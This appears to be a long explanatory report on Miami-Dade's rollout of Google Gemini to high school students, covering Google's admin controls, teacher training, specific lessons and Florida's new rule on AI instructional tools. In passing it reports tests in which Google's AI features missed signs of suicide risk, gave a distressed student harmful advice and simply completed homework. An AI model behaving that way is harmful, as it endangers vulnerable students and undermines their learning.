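On 3 November 2026 Google reversed its approach to defaults. *Designing responsible AI for learning* (Phillips, 2026) announced a wider release of Guided Learning and new controls for four products: Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom and Google Search. All four will be "entirely off" on school students' accounts unless an administrator enables them, according to the announcement as quoted in *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools* (Schwartz, 2026).

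The change has not taken effect. *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI* (McNeal, 2026) reported that Google planned it for next year, and *Google Plans to Put Search and Gemini Behind School Admin Controls* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported on 6 November that the company had not set a date. Google is moving faster with Guided Learning, which it began releasing in Classroom worldwide that week and planned to test in Search at selected American schools, according to *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide* (Rojas, 2026).

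Search is on the list because it now generates its own AI answers. In July 2026 Common Sense Media (2026) rated those features an "unacceptable" risk to children, its worst rating, and complained that schools could not turn them off. According to Torney, the features completed all 180 homework assignments testers gave them and missed signs of suicide risk.

Schools can already turn off the Search service for students, but Google's *Turn Search and Assistant on or off for users* explains that those students can still get AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above the results, much as if they had signed out. The November change would let schools block the AI answers on student accounts, but only by blocking Search too. Students at schools that do so will see a message that Search is unavailable.

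McNeal reported that schools restricting the AI tools would lose Search, but *How Will Google's New AI Search Policy Affect Schools?* (Ross, 2026), an educator's commentary, describes separate controls for each product, so a district might be able to turn on Search and leave the Gemini chatbot off. On either account, schools probably won't be able to have Google Search without AI answers.

Phillips defended the change by arguing that schools should control AI in their classrooms. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, said Google was "throwing the baby out with the bathwater", NewsRadio WIOD reported. Schools can use another search engine, as Ross points out, but they would have to check its AI features and privacy terms first.

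WIOD, a Miami station, did not report which option Miami-Dade would take. The district told families on 11 August that it was continuing to use Gemini, but that was almost three months before Google's announcement. For high school students to keep Gemini, an administrator will have to turn it on again under the new default. The decision is harder for elementary and middle schools, whose students were left out of the 2025 rollout. If those students have Google accounts, the district will now have to accept AI answers in their searches or find them another search engine.

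## Teacher training, classroom use and reactions

Account settings can block some answers, but teachers still have to decide when a class should use Gemini and check what students learn from it. Miami-Dade started training staff in AI about a year before it gave high school students the chatbot, yet most of its teachers had not taken the training when the rollout began.

### The AI Institute

The district calls its training programme the AI Institute. At a January 2025 conference covered in EdTech Magazine's *FETC 2025* (2025), two of the district's curriculum support specialists, Susan Leyva-Bostick and Jeannette Tejeda, explained how they had set it up. They began with a needs assessment to find out where administrators, teachers and office staff were struggling. Then they invited all types of employees to apply but deliberately limited the number they accepted, because Leyva-Bostick reasoned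 that people want to join a club that has left them out.

The programme's first cohort had 200 participants. A summer cohort took 100 school support staff, and the programme eventually served nearly 450 people in a session. Sessions were all live on Google Meet, and the organisers never shared recordings. Participants who met every requirement earned a microcredential, a small certificate awarded by the district.

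Limiting the places in the training created demand. Employees were begging to join the next cohort, according to EdTech Magazine, and graduates were taking the lessons back to their schools. But a voluntary programme mostly attracts people who already like the technology. Teachers who distrust chatbots or didn't apply still have students with Gemini on their accounts, and they can't catch up from a recording. Limiting places made sense while only staff had Gemini, but it became harder to defend once every high school student had it.

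By May 2025 the institute offered dozens of live sessions, with titles such as "Transform your lesson planning with AI!", WLRN reported. In one, Tejeda taught AI fundamentals to about a dozen educators. She briefly explained how chatbots generate text and warned that they can produce biased or false answers and put privacy at risk. She told the teachers to read any chatbot text closely before showing it to students, because the teacher has to be "that final barrier". Then she showed them how to write a detailed prompt, such as one asking for a 10-question quiz for fifth graders on two-digit division.

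Tejeda's rule works well for that quiz, because a teacher can solve ten division problems in a few minutes and throw out any bad ones. It works much less well when students use Gemini themselves, because they see each reply before the teacher does. In a class of 25, the teacher would have 25 conversations to check, and can't open the transcripts afterwards without administrator rights. The teacher has to build the check into the assignment, which is a different skill from writing a good prompt. The institute may well teach that skill elsewhere, perhaps in its session on teaching writing, but the tutorial WLRN described was about teachers' own use.

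### How many teachers took part

About 1,000 educators had been trained by launch, equal to about 6% of the district's 17,000 teachers. The share of teachers who had been trained may have been slightly lower, because the institute also admitted support staff.

The district hasn't published the share of high school teachers it trained, which matters more than the overall share because only high school students were getting Gemini. If high schools have four-thirteenths of the district's teachers, matching their share of the grades, roughly 5,200 teach there. Even if all 1,000 trained educators were among them, only about 19% of high school teachers would have taken the district's training by the time Gemini reached their students. At 450 people a session, the institute would have needed about 36 more sessions to train the remaining 16,000 teachers.

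In August 2025, 23 of the district's secondary teachers attended a three-day workshop at Florida International University, according to the university's *Empowering Educators for the AI Era* (2025). The university ran it with Code.org, which produces computer science courses for schools. Participants wrote Python programs, built predictive models and discussed data ethics, so the workshop prepared them to teach about AI more than to supervise the use of Gemini.

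A year later, the education company Pearson (2026) taught nearly 200 teachers a course on AI basics, prompting, privacy and classroom uses. It held the course on 7 August and planned to run the certification exams through the fall.

| Date | Provider | People | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | the district, in WLRN | more than 1,000 | educators trained over the previous year |
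| August 2025 | Florida International University | 23 | teachers who attended |
| October 2025 | Google, in Gomes | 18,000 | teachers to whom Google would provide a course |
| August 2026 | Pearson | nearly 200 | teachers who attended, before the exams |

If nobody attended twice, the people in the first, second and fourth rows add up to about 1,220, or 7% of 17,000. The true share could be much higher by now, because the institute has probably run more sessions since May 2025 and some teachers will have finished Google's course. But neither the district nor Google has published completion figures, and offering a course doesn't show that teachers took it. A board member could ask how many current teachers at each high school have completed any AI course.

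Training every teacher first would have delayed the rollout, perhaps by years. A quicker precaution is to introduce students to the chatbot in a lesson. Jiang reported that students at Plymouth High School in Ohio first opened Gemini on 28 August 2026 in a social studies class, where their teacher supervised them as they learned to write prompts that get useful and accurate information. One trained teacher per grade could run similar lessons for a whole school.

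### Training from Google and other companies

Google promised all 18,000 teachers a course called Generative AI for Educators. It also offered the district's educators training and certification through the Gemini Academy programme. Gomes wrote that the goal was to help them use AI "more efficiently and effectively" and so improve learning.

The case for letting Google train teachers is mostly practical. The company knows its own product and can revise a course when a feature changes. It can also enrol thousands of people at once, which the institute's live sessions can't do. NBC News' *Inside Google's AI training for teachers* (2026) reports that Google released free online modules in May 2026 on making study guides, planning lessons and finding where students are stuck, and planned to add more every month from September. Money is another reason. School board member Roberto Alonso has complained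 that Florida's districts receive mandates without funding, and in an interview for CodeAI's *The Urgent Need for Teacher Training* he argued that unfunded policies "turn into failures". A free course from Google is better than no course, and recent surveys found that most American teachers had received no guidance on using AI in their work.

One objection to Google training teachers is that the company gains when they use Gemini more, and may not teach them when not to use it. In June 2026 Google flew 70 educators to its California headquarters for two free days of training, partly on how to win over reluctant colleagues. In one exercise, NBC News reported, participants imagined a veteran English teacher who dismissed AI as a fad. They planned to show her how Gemini could cut hours of preparation to two minutes, without arguing with her or letting her list all her fears uninterrupted. The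 exercise left no room for the conclusion that she might be right about her own class.

Court filings also revealed an undated presentation in which Google treated schools as a "pipeline of future users". A Google spokesperson said the heavily redacted documents "mischaracterize our work" and that the company was responding to demand from schools.

None of this shows that the Miami-Dade course is bad. The California event was a separate programme, and its speakers emphasised that humans should stay involved whenever anyone uses AI. The presentation is better evidence of Google's incentives than of the content of its course for teachers. Still, a district should expect a vendor's course to cover a product's features more thoroughly than the reasons not to use it.

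Other providers have their own interests. Pearson sells educational content and assessments. The American Federation of Teachers, a national union, offers its 1.8 million members free AI training in partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Education International's *United States* (2025). Broward, which chose Copilot, planned its own training blueprint for August 2025, but its IT director told WLRN (2025) that the district was working closely with Microsoft. The university workshop in Miami was not promoting Gemini, although it used a Google teaching tool, and it reached only 23 people.

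The AI Institute appears to be the training most independent of Google, since district employees designed it and teach it. It would make sense for Google to teach how to operate Gemini and for the institute to cover harder questions, such as which assignments students should do without AI and what to do when Gemini is wrong.

### A simulated President Kennedy

Superintendent Jose Dotres told WLRN in August 2025 that schools should teach students that "what you get from AI you have to make it yours". The documented lessons vary in how much they require students to do this.

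Tracy Lowd teaches social studies at Southwest Miami Senior High. In April 2025 she had her two dozen 11th graders ask Gemini to act like John F. Kennedy and explain the "new frontier", his programme of economic and social policies, according to WLRN. The students had already read about Kennedy and discussed the programme. The chatbot wrote several paragraphs in Kennedy's manner, with phrases such as "my fellow Americans". Lowd then asked the class whether the simulation accurately reflected the speeches they had studied.

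Most of the learning in this lesson comes from comparing the chatbot with the reading, which students can only do if they have read about Kennedy first.

The students found the simulations "awkward" and "weird" but still credible. Ashley Acedo, 17, said Gemini "did a very good job of impersonating JFK". These comments mainly describe how the text sounded, and a convincing voice can make a false statement harder to spot. For example, a student paying attention to style would probably not notice if the simulated Kennedy took credit for signing the Civil Rights Act, which Lyndon Johnson signed in 1964, after Kennedy's death.

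To catch errors in Gemini's replies, a teacher could have each student underline three factual claims and find support for each in a real speech or the textbook. Students could also compare replies with a neighbour, since the same prompt produces different text each time. They should double-check any claim that appears on only one screen, although Gemini can repeat the same mistake on all of them. The teacher should also check later essays for invented lines presented as real Kennedy quotations.

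### Feedback on *Oedipus Rex* paragraphs

Maria Chirino, an English teacher at the same school, asked her 10th graders to write a paragraph on whether people have free will or fate controls them. They had been reading *Oedipus Rex*, the Greek tragedy about a king who fulfils the prophecy he tried to escape. For the first time, she had the class ask Gemini for feedback before she graded the work herself.

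Karen Valdeon, 16, argued for free will. She pasted her paragraph into Gemini along with Chirino's grading standards, which gave points for clear arguments and good use of examples. Gemini said her ideas flowed "pretty well", her thesis was clear and her examples were relevant. It gave her 5 points, a perfect score, and said it hadn't noticed any major errors. The students then submitted their paragraphs to Chirino, who said she would also review the chatbot's assessments.

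Valdeon had to write the paragraph and decide what to do with the comments, though they left her little to change. Chirino valued the exercise because students "could rewrite the paragraphs right away" instead of waiting a day or two for her to return their work, but a student with full marks has no obvious reason to rewrite.

The 5 may have been fair. WLRN did not report what grade Chirino gave, and a single score can't show whether Gemini is too generous. Chirino was going to grade the same paragraphs, so she could compare her scores with Gemini's. She would need to grade them before seeing Gemini's scores, which might influence hers. If Gemini gave full marks to 20 of 25 students and she gave them to six, she would know not to rely on it to identify who needed help. She could also delete the examples from a good paragraph and resubmit it. If the score stayed at 5, Gemini wasn't applying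 her standards.

A student could also have Gemini write the paragraph and then ask it for a grade. Chirino had worried about this: "I was initially skeptical because I thought kids would try to generate their paragraphs." She changed her mind after trying the exercise with her 12th-grade literature class, where students liked the instant feedback. Their reaction is a good reason to continue, but it doesn't settle her original worry, because students who cheated would get instant feedback too. Having students write a first draft on paper in class would address most of that worry, as would asking a few of them to explain aloud why they chose a particular example.

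### Reviewing a test, and tools that teachers made

Google's *How teachers and students in Miami are using AI in the classroom* describes a late October 2025 visit by a Google employee to Jessica Collazo's class at Southwest Miami, which was going over a recent exam. The students reviewed the questions in a class notebook on NotebookLM, a Google research assistant that works from documents its users supply, then used Guided Learning to explore why they had got particular answers wrong. Meanwhile, Collazo moved around the room and gave more students individual attention.

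This can be better than reading out the correct answers if each student works out the mistake. But only the student knows what went wrong, so someone who misread a question may get a long explanation of a concept they already understood, accept it and move on. Guided Learning may also just supply the answer, as Common Sense Media's testers found when they gave it homework. If the notebook contains an error, the explanation may repeat it.

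Collazo's walk around the room was probably the best safeguard in the lesson, because a teacher who stops at a desk can ask the student to close the laptop and explain why the first answer was wrong. Google said the aim was to help students retain information. A new question on the same point a week or two later would test whether they had, but Google did not report any such result or name the subject of the exam.

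The company's account briefly mentions two other teachers. One had never coded before and used Gemini to create a trivia game for her students. The other, who teaches Advanced Placement English, a college-level course, made a Gem that served as a writing assistant for students working on an argumentative essay. According to Kelly, in *4 Ways Schools Are Using Google AI Tools*, Google had also publicised Miami-Dade examples earlier in 2025. Teachers made quizzes and answer keys with Gemini, and students used it to make study materials or get help while the teacher was busy with someone else.

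Tejeda's rule covers the game and the quizzes, since the teacher can try both before class. If the teacher misses an error in an answer key, the first sign may be several strong students getting the same question wrong. The writing assistant is harder to supervise. A teacher who compares the essays may notice that many make the same points in the same order, which would suggest that the Gem supplied the argument as well as advice on writing it.

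### SAT practice without a teacher

In February 2026, the district announced full-length SAT practice tests in Gemini that do not involve a lesson. High school students sign in with their district credentials, take a test and get personalised feedback. All parents and high school students received an email with instructions, according to Miami-Dade County Public Schools.

The student has to set aside a couple of hours, answer without help and then review the mistakes. Nobody supervises, so a student can look up answers in another window, or read the score and skip the feedback. Gemini could also explain a question badly, even though the material comes from a test-preparation company. The simplest check for a parent or counsellor is to compare the result with an official practice test taken under supervision. If the Gemini score is much higher, either the student had help or Gemini's test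 is easier than the real one.

The district said the exams would help "bridge the 'opportunity gap'" in college admissions. Free practice tests were already available. In May 2024, *Issue 5, Vol. 64* (2024) of highlights, the student magazine at Coral Gables Senior High, directed readers to tests with answer keys on the website of the College Board, which runs the SAT. Gemini adds instant feedback, which could help students who can't afford a tutor, if they use it and the feedback is good.

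The free practice SATs also don't seem to be exclusive to Miami-Dade, since a banner on one version of the page with Valle's announcement advertises them without mentioning the district. Miami-Dade's main contribution was therefore to tell every family about them. The district has not published how many students have taken one or whether their scores improved.

### Why Southwest Miami can't stand for the district

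The Kennedy, *Oedipus* and test-review lessons all took place at Southwest Miami Senior High. The New York Times reported from there in spring 2025, and Google chose the same school for its visit that October, so the two accounts are less independent than they look.

Southwest is an unusual school. WLRN called it "tech-friendly" and listed a variety of Advanced Placement and computing classes, including a college-level AI course that the University of Florida developed. Yechivi named Southwest and Miami Edison Senior High as two schools that had opened AI magnet programmes, which are specialised courses of study meant to attract students from a wider area. Students in Southwest's programme take AI courses every year and build applications and games, according to NBC6's December 2024 television report *This is how South Florida schools are using AI in the classroom*. Vicky Lazo, the lead teacher,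 told the station that students "need to be aware of bias" and learn to use AI responsibly.

Southwest has about 2,500 students, roughly 2.4% of the 105,000 who got access to Gemini. Some of its students had studied AI before they got Gemini, and their teachers were willing to try it in front of a reporter. Their lessons are useful examples for other teachers, but a school with few computing classes and no trained staff might use Gemini very differently, or hardly at all.

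Sabba Quidwai, an education consultant who took part in the CodeAI interview with Alonso, argued that poorer schools tend to use technology for drill while wealthier ones use it to change what students do. Quidwai called this a "digital-use divide". The interview included no Miami figures to support the claim, but the district could test it by comparing assignments from schools in different neighbourhoods.

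### Other voices

Evidence from other schools is limited. Mark Godinez, a teacher at South Dade Senior High, said that the university workshop provided "the confidence to teach AI to students in grades 9-12". The university chose his comment for an article promoting its work, so it does not show what the other 22 participants thought.

Students at Coral Gables Senior High were writing about AI before the rollout. In the May 2024 issue of *highlights*, principal Tony Ullivarri warned that AI output "does not belong to the student" and that handing it in could be plagiarism. Stacey Sime Lanang, a junior, thought AI could be extremely beneficial in certain cases. By September 2025, teachers there had started showing classes the rules for AI use, according to a story on the school's news site, CavsConnect, headlined "Ai In The Classroom: Learning Or Shortcut?" The concern about cheating that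 led to the 2023 block evidently remained.

Some of the sharpest criticism came from the Miami Herald's editorial board, which called the classroom use of AI "both exciting and troubling" in *Florida lawmakers*. The board feared that critical thinking would decline and that power would shift from teachers to technology, and it asked the state to regulate. It still supported teaching students about AI, which it called "the only responsible path".

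The editorial is weaker evidence of classroom use. It stated that 100,000 students "are now using" Gemini, but that is the number who had access to it. Its examples, essay grading and historical impersonations, came from the Times report and were therefore from Southwest Miami. Chirino also still planned to grade her students' paragraphs herself.

Alonso told CodeAI about a complaint that a student had lost marks for using AI on an assignment while the teacher's own course materials were AI-generated. Alonso blamed the lack of shared norms and said teachers need training in how to talk openly with students about ethical use. The tiered framework that the board ordered in August 2025 would cover students' use of AI. Teachers could address their own use by telling the class which materials came from a chatbot.

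Parents' objections have focused on screens in general. In July 2026, after a year of complaints from parents and education advocates, the district presented a report on classroom screen time that Alonso had requested. The district aims to limit students in kindergarten to 8th grade to 90 minutes a week on digital learning tools, according to WLRN's *How much time do Miami-Dade County students spend on screens* (2026). Alonso said the report should reassure parents that computers were not replacing teachers.

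That reassurance doesn't apply to Gemini in high schools. The report covered programs such as i-Ready, which sets reading and mathematics exercises, but left out computer time for assignments set by individual teachers, so it would not include lessons like Lowd's and Chirino's. At the same meeting, board member Monica Colucci praised AI's "wonderful possibilities" but said children must first learn to think for themselves, so that they can judge whether an answer is accurate. Daniel Mateo told WLRN that officials had used Gemini to develop a website advising parents on healthy screen time.

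United Teachers of Dade, the local teachers' union, does not appear to have taken a public position on Gemini. Its silence could mean that members are content, that they disagree or that they have more pressing concerns, such as pay.

No survey of Miami-Dade's teachers or students about Gemini seems to have been published, and national polls are a poor substitute. In a Pew Research Center poll that NBC6 cited before the rollout, a quarter of public school teachers thought AI did more harm than good, 6% thought it did more good than harm, and about 32% saw an even mix. In a 2026 EdWeek survey, 61% of educators said most parents felt there was too much technology in schools, but the survey recorded educators' impressions of parents' views, and the question covered far more than chatbots.

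The district could run its own survey cheaply, since it has every teacher's and student's email address. It should draw a random sample from all its high schools, because an open invitation would mostly attract enthusiasts and opponents. It could ask teachers whether they have had any training, whether their classes used Gemini in the past month and whether they have found errors in its answers. Students should be able to answer anonymously, or few will admit to having it write their essays.

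## District and state rules on student use

When Tracy Lowd's class questioned a simulated President Kennedy in April 2025, the district had no formal rules on how much AI students could use in their assignments. The school board ordered some that August, but the district does not appear to have published them. Florida has since approved its own rules, which every district must write into its policy by 1 July 2027.

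### What the school board ordered

The board started by approving a general review on 13 March 2024. Under the item, proposed by Monica Colucci, then the board's vice chair, the superintendent had to review the laws and board policies that apply to AI and start changing the policies "if necessary". According to the district's published text, he also had to find out how much the district was already using AI, explain how it selected its tools and compile the data it used to measure AI's effect on learning. The results were due on 12 June 2024.

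Two other parts of the item were weaker, requiring the superintendent only to "explore the feasibility" of teaching parents about AI and of having the district's Technology Advisory Committee assess AI products. He could meet both requirements by reporting that neither idea was practical.

Roberto Alonso's school board item for 11 September 2024, *Ethical and Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) for High School Students* (Miami-Dade County Public Schools, 2024), mainly proposed exploring an "AI Hour of Code" that December, so that every secondary student would spend at least an hour on AI and its ethical use. The superintendent would also look into lessons on bias, privacy and AI's effect on jobs. Eight of the nine board members sponsored the item, so it almost certainly passed.

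Under the same item, the superintendent only had to explore developing a "District AI framework" for "educator support, parent communications, and safety". This 2024 framework was separate from the tiered framework of the following year and did not cover what students could hand in.

The board ordered rules for assignments on 12 August 2025, 17 months after Colucci's item. Alonso proposed this item too. Under Miami-Dade County Public Schools' *Developing Districtwide Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Schools* (2025), the superintendent had to:

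- write districtwide guidance on AI in student learning, with a tiered framework that teachers can apply to each task, from no AI to "full integration"
- recommend any changes to district rules needed to describe acceptable use and make the consequences of misuse consistent
- create resources that explain the district's expectations to families and students
- report back with proposals at a committee meeting on 1 October 2025.

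Under the board item, the superintendent writes the guidelines and the academics and technology committee receives them, though WLRN reported that the board had instructed the committee to create them. A parent looking for a draft could start with the superintendent's office. The item required the superintendent to recommend new disciplinary language only if he thought the existing rules needed it, while WLRN reported that the rulebook should outline disciplinary actions.

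### Access came before the rules

By the August vote, high school students had been using Gemini in class for months. Axios' *AI "is here." Miami-Dade Public Schools wants to create guidelines* reported that Gemini was already available in grades 9 to 12 and that officials had said at a workshop the week before that the district had not yet introduced a formal framework for staff or students.

Axios must have published its story in August 2025, on the day of the board's vote on the tiered framework or shortly before, although the web address contains the date 12 August 2024, which would put this admission before the rollout. The story previews the vote at a board meeting on "Tuesday", and 12 August was a Tuesday in 2025 but a Monday in 2024. Axios also looked back to the board's vote of March 2024 and expected proposals in October, which matches the 2025 item.

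Lourdes Diaz, the district's chief academic officer, told the board that "this is new territory nationwide" and that staff were only beginning to add AI to teachers' pacing guides, the schedules for covering each course. Rules written before anyone has taught with a chatbot involve a lot of guesswork, and the spring lessons gave the district some experience to base its rules on.

The district could have issued a temporary one-sentence rule telling students to use AI on an assignment only with the teacher's permission and to say when they had used it. That would have covered most cases. Alonso's item warned of problems when "students and families lack clarity about what is permitted", and more than 100,000 students lacked that clarity when the board voted.

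### What the district has published since

The district does not appear to have published the guidance, the tiers, any requirement to disclose AI use or any penalty specific to AI. Staff may have presented proposals to the committee on 1 October 2025 without posting them where families would look. Some schools also have their own rules, as Coral Gables Senior High did before the district's proposals were due.

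The district documents that are public don't fill the gap:

- **Technology policy.** A copy of board policy 7540.03, *Student Responsible Use of Technology, Social Media, and District Network Systems* (2023), requires "appropriate and responsible use" of district technology. The board last revised that version on 16 August 2023, well before students had Gemini.
- **2025 amendments.** In July 2025 the board announced plans to amend that policy and its policy on student conduct. School Board of Miami-Dade County's *Notice of Intended Action* (2025) gives two new state laws, updates to district practices and clarification as the reasons. The notice came out three weeks before the board ordered the AI guidance, so it can't have been a response to that order.
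- **2026 amendments.** In September 2026 the board gave notice of changes to its policies on digital applications and on staff use of technology. The stated reason in School Board of Miami-Dade County's *Notice of Intended Action* (2026) is social media.
- **Family handbook.** The contents list in Miami-Dade County Public Schools' *Parent/Student Handbook* (2026), for the 2025–26 school year, goes from "Alumni305" to before- and after-school care, with no heading for artificial intelligence in between. The handbook could still cover AI under another heading.

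The current conduct code may also cover AI, but the easiest version to find is Miami-Dade County Public Schools' *Code of Student Conduct* (2023) for secondary schools. Parents and students must sign and return a page confirming they have reviewed it. The code would be a good place for AI rules, since the district already has to get that page to every family.

A parent who wants a definite answer can file a public records request for the current conduct code and whatever the superintendent presented to the committee on 1 October 2025. If the district has a framework, it should be able to provide it quickly.

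### Punishing AI misuse without an AI rule

A school can discipline a student for misusing AI even if its rules never mention AI. In *Harris v. Adams*, a case from Hingham High School in Massachusetts, a student had permission to use AI to brainstorm topics and find sources. The school accused him of copying AI text, including citations to publications that don't exist. He received a failing grade, a Saturday detention and exclusion from the National Honor Society. He argued that the handbook didn't mention AI, but the court upheld the discipline under the school's existing rules on plagiarism and unauthorised technology (Curran and Goo, *Disciplining AI Use*, 2025).

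Curran and Goo, of the University of Florida, read 73 conduct codes from Florida's school districts for 2024–25. Only 17 (23%) mentioned AI. All 73 covered digital misuse and 93% covered academic dishonesty, so most districts could have punished AI cheating under general rules, as Hingham did. But general rules don't specify whether asking Gemini for an outline counts as cheating.

None of the 17 codes banned AI completely, and 16 specified possible punishments. These ranged from a call to parents, lost privileges or a zero on the assignment to suspension, expulsion or legal action, depending on the code and on how serious or frequent the offence was. Because the punishments vary so much, students need to know which offences lead to which ones.

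Some rules were also poorly worded. Martin County's definition of cheating included "the use of Artificial Intelligence for academic purposes", which, taken literally, would cover asking AI for help with a calculus problem. Hernando County prohibited using AI for assignments without the teacher's permission. That rule is clearer, but what students are allowed to do can vary from one classroom to the next.

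Volusia County's rules are the most useful model in the study. Students may use AI to brainstorm, understand a difficult text or improve their grammar, but most of the thinking and writing must be their own. They must cite significant ideas or phrases they take from AI, and if they use it for feedback on their writing, they must provide "fully transparent citation". They may not submit AI text as original work, invent data with AI or use it where a teacher has prohibited it. Miami-Dade could adopt most of these rules without waiting for a tiered framework.

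Other districts have acted more recently. Lake County put flexible AI guidance in its 2026–27 conduct code while it prepared a formal policy, according to ClickOrlando's *AI in Central Florida classrooms* (2026). Washington's *Palm Beach County schools adopt limits for artificial intelligence use* (2026) reports that the county's board adopted a policy on 15 April 2026 that lets teachers limit or prohibit AI on any assignment and bars it from standardised tests unless there is a documented exception.

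Consistent penalties also matter for fairness. Curran and Goo cite a national survey in which 64% of teachers reported student discipline cases related to generative AI in 2023–24, but only 28% had received training on how to respond to suspected misuse. The results also suggested that students who rely on school devices may face more discipline over AI. In Miami-Dade, administrators can search chats only on school accounts, so if the district relies on those records to catch cheating, it will mostly catch students who use Gemini through their school accounts.

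### One essay under four tiers

Washington State's education office, OSPI (2024), published a five-step scale to help students understand the different ways to use AI. The four tiers below are a made-up example, not Miami-Dade's rules. They apply to one assignment, an 800-word history essay on why Florida's land boom collapsed in 1926.

| Illustrative tier | What the student may do with Gemini | What the student hands in |
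|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | nothing | an essay written in class |
| 1: Planning | ask for possible causes to research | the essay, research notes and a sentence on how Gemini helped |
| 2: Feedback | also paste in a finished draft and ask for comments | both drafts and a list of the comments accepted or rejected |
| 3: Full use | have Gemini write a draft | Gemini's draft with every claim checked and corrected, plus a short spoken defence |

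Tiers 0 and 1 suit a teacher who wants to know whether students can build an argument. Tier 3 tests whether they can find mistakes in a draft, such as the claim that the hurricane of September 1926 caused a slump that had begun months earlier. A student with no knowledge of the land boom would do badly at that, so tier 3 works best near the end of a unit.

Some uses of Gemini are hard to place in a tier. For example, a student at tier 1 might ask for an outline. Many teenagers would call that planning, but the outline contains the structure of the argument, which the teacher may intend to grade. The framework should therefore give two or three examples of what each tier allows and forbids, not just a label such as "planning." The teacher should also write the tier on the assignment sheet so that nobody has to remember it.

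The rules are difficult to enforce at every tier except the first, where students write under supervision. For homework, a teacher can ask for notes and drafts, but a determined student can fake those too.

The penalties should be lighter for students who disclose that they used Gemini, because students who would get a zero either way have little reason to say so. If a student at tier 1 discloses that Gemini wrote an outline, the teacher could have the student redo the plan for full credit. A student who hides Gemini's role could lose marks or face the school's ordinary penalty for cheating.

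### How Florida's rule came about

The state acted after the legislature failed to pass an AI law that Governor Ron DeSantis wanted in 2026, according to WGCU's *New requirement given to Florida's schools* (2026). He wanted the law to include rights for parents over children's use of chatbots. One version of the Senate bill would have let parents opt their children out of AI in lessons, the Miami Herald reported. The Florida Senate's *Senator Amendment, Bill No. CS for SB 482* (2026) was stricter. It would have barred AI instructional tools before grade 6 and required schools to notify parents before a student received a login.

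The Florida Department of Education then proposed amending Rule 6A-1.0957, which already required districts to have internet safety policies, so that the policies would also cover AI.

The July version of the proposal would have let parents limit how long their children used an AI tool and required districts to comply by January, according to The Capitolist's *Parental Choice Provided for Artificial Intelligence Tools in Schools* (2026). The version that went to the State Board of Education on 16 September had no time limits and gave districts until 1 July 2027 to comply.

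The board approved the rule, but no separate copy of the adopted text seems to be public. The requirements below therefore come from the version put to the vote, Florida Department of Education's *Internet Safety Policy*, which still has a blank for the amendment date in its history line. Florida State Board of Education's *Approval of Amendment to Rule 6A-1.0957, Internet Safety Policy* (2026) lists it as the supporting document for the vote. News coverage after the vote is consistent with this version on the main point. Saunders (2026), in *Florida adopts classroom AI rules requiring parental permission*, reported that parents would have to opt in before students interact directly with AI tools. District lawyers should still work from the final text in the state's administrative code.

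### What the rule requires

The rule applies to an "artificial intelligence instructional tool", meaning software that uses generative AI and that a school makes available to students for learning. Gemini for Education clearly qualifies, but a student's personal chatbot account doesn't because the school didn't provide it. Staff tools that never interact with students are also exempt, so teachers could keep using Gemini to plan lessons whatever parents decide. Google Search with AI answers may well qualify if a district turns it on for lessons, and students would then need a parent's permission to use it.

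**Notice and consent.** When a district approves a tool, it must tell parents in plain language what the tool is called, which grades and subjects will use it, how students will interact with it and how to object to its content. If students will use it directly, the district must also let parents opt them in. The notice must describe a non-AI alternative that is "substantively comparable in instructional quality and access" for students whose parents don't opt in, including those whose parents never reply.

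A district can easily list the subject for a mathematics tutor, but doing so for a general chatbot like Gemini is awkward because students can use it for every subject. The amendment also has no separate provision for students who turn 18 before they graduate, as many seniors do.

Each district must keep an up-to-date public list of the AI tools it has approved. It must also report to the Department of Education which grades and subjects use each tool, how often students use it and for how long. The report won't cover individual students or teachers, but it would be the first regular report of how much Miami-Dade's students use Gemini. The rule does not require the state to publish these figures, so parents may have to request them.

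Tools must keep records of students' interactions for at least 30 days so that parents can ask to see them. Districts may review the chats for accuracy and suitability, but the tools can't subject students to undisclosed behaviour monitoring or psychological profiling, so a district that reads chats should tell families.

**Academic integrity.** District policies must cover plagiarism, permitted classroom use and ways to verify that students wrote their own work. Where appropriate, students should be able to show what they know through drafts, reflections on how they used AI and work done without it. A tiered framework could meet much of this requirement, so to comply with state rules, Miami-Dade now needs something like the guidance its board ordered in 2025.

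**Accuracy and effectiveness.** Districts must ensure that AI tools are "accurate, transparent, viewpoint neutral" and accessible to people with disabilities. All chatbots make errors, so the state will presumably accept some, but the rule sets no threshold. Districts must also review whether each tool helps students learn. Vendors must disclose known limitations and any independent studies of their product, but a district may approve a tool that hasn't been studied.

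Vendors of approved tools may not sell student data or use it to profile students or train commercial AI models. Districts must give priority to vendors that store and process the data in the United States.

Districts may not deploy AI that is "designed, marketed, or configured" to meet students' social or emotional needs or to simulate friendship. They also may not deploy AI that uses human-like features to keep students talking.

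Gemini probably meets this last requirement, though this is arguable. Valle promoted it in Miami-Dade as a "personalized learning companion", which in context meant help with schoolwork, and it refused romantic role-play in Common Sense Media's tests. But the rule depends on what a tool is designed and marketed for, so a product could comply and still give a distressed student terrible advice, as Gemini did in the same tests. The simulated Kennedy would comply because Lowd's purpose was to teach history rather than to keep her students chatting.

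The rule also requires training for teachers and administrators. It requires an extra review of tools for pre-kindergarten to grade 5, which won't affect Miami-Dade's high schools.

### How Miami-Dade compares

Miami-Dade doesn't have to meet these requirements yet. The table compares them with what the district is known to have done by late 2026.

| Requirement by 1 July 2027 | Miami-Dade so far | Missing or unknown |
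|---|---|---|
| Notice to parents | told families in August 2026 that Gemini was continuing | subjects, how to object, the alternative |
| Opt-in consent | offers Gemini to every high school student | any consent step |
| Comparable non-AI option | none announced | alternatives for each kind of lesson |
| Public list of AI tools | no list known | the list |
| 30 days of records | Google keeps chats for 18 months by default | whether the district changed the setting |
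| Academic integrity rules | ordered in August 2025 | the published rules |
| Staff training | just over 1,000 educators by May 2025 | most teachers, and all training on the new rule |
| Effectiveness review | planned an audit in 2025 | any results |
| Report on use | no figures published | frequency and duration of use |
| No training of commercial models on student data | chose Gemini partly for this promise | the signed contract |

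The district is best placed to comply with the rules on records and data, where Google's standard terms meet most of the requirements. Turning chat history off could still put the district in breach, because Google would then delete conversations long before the required 30 days were up.

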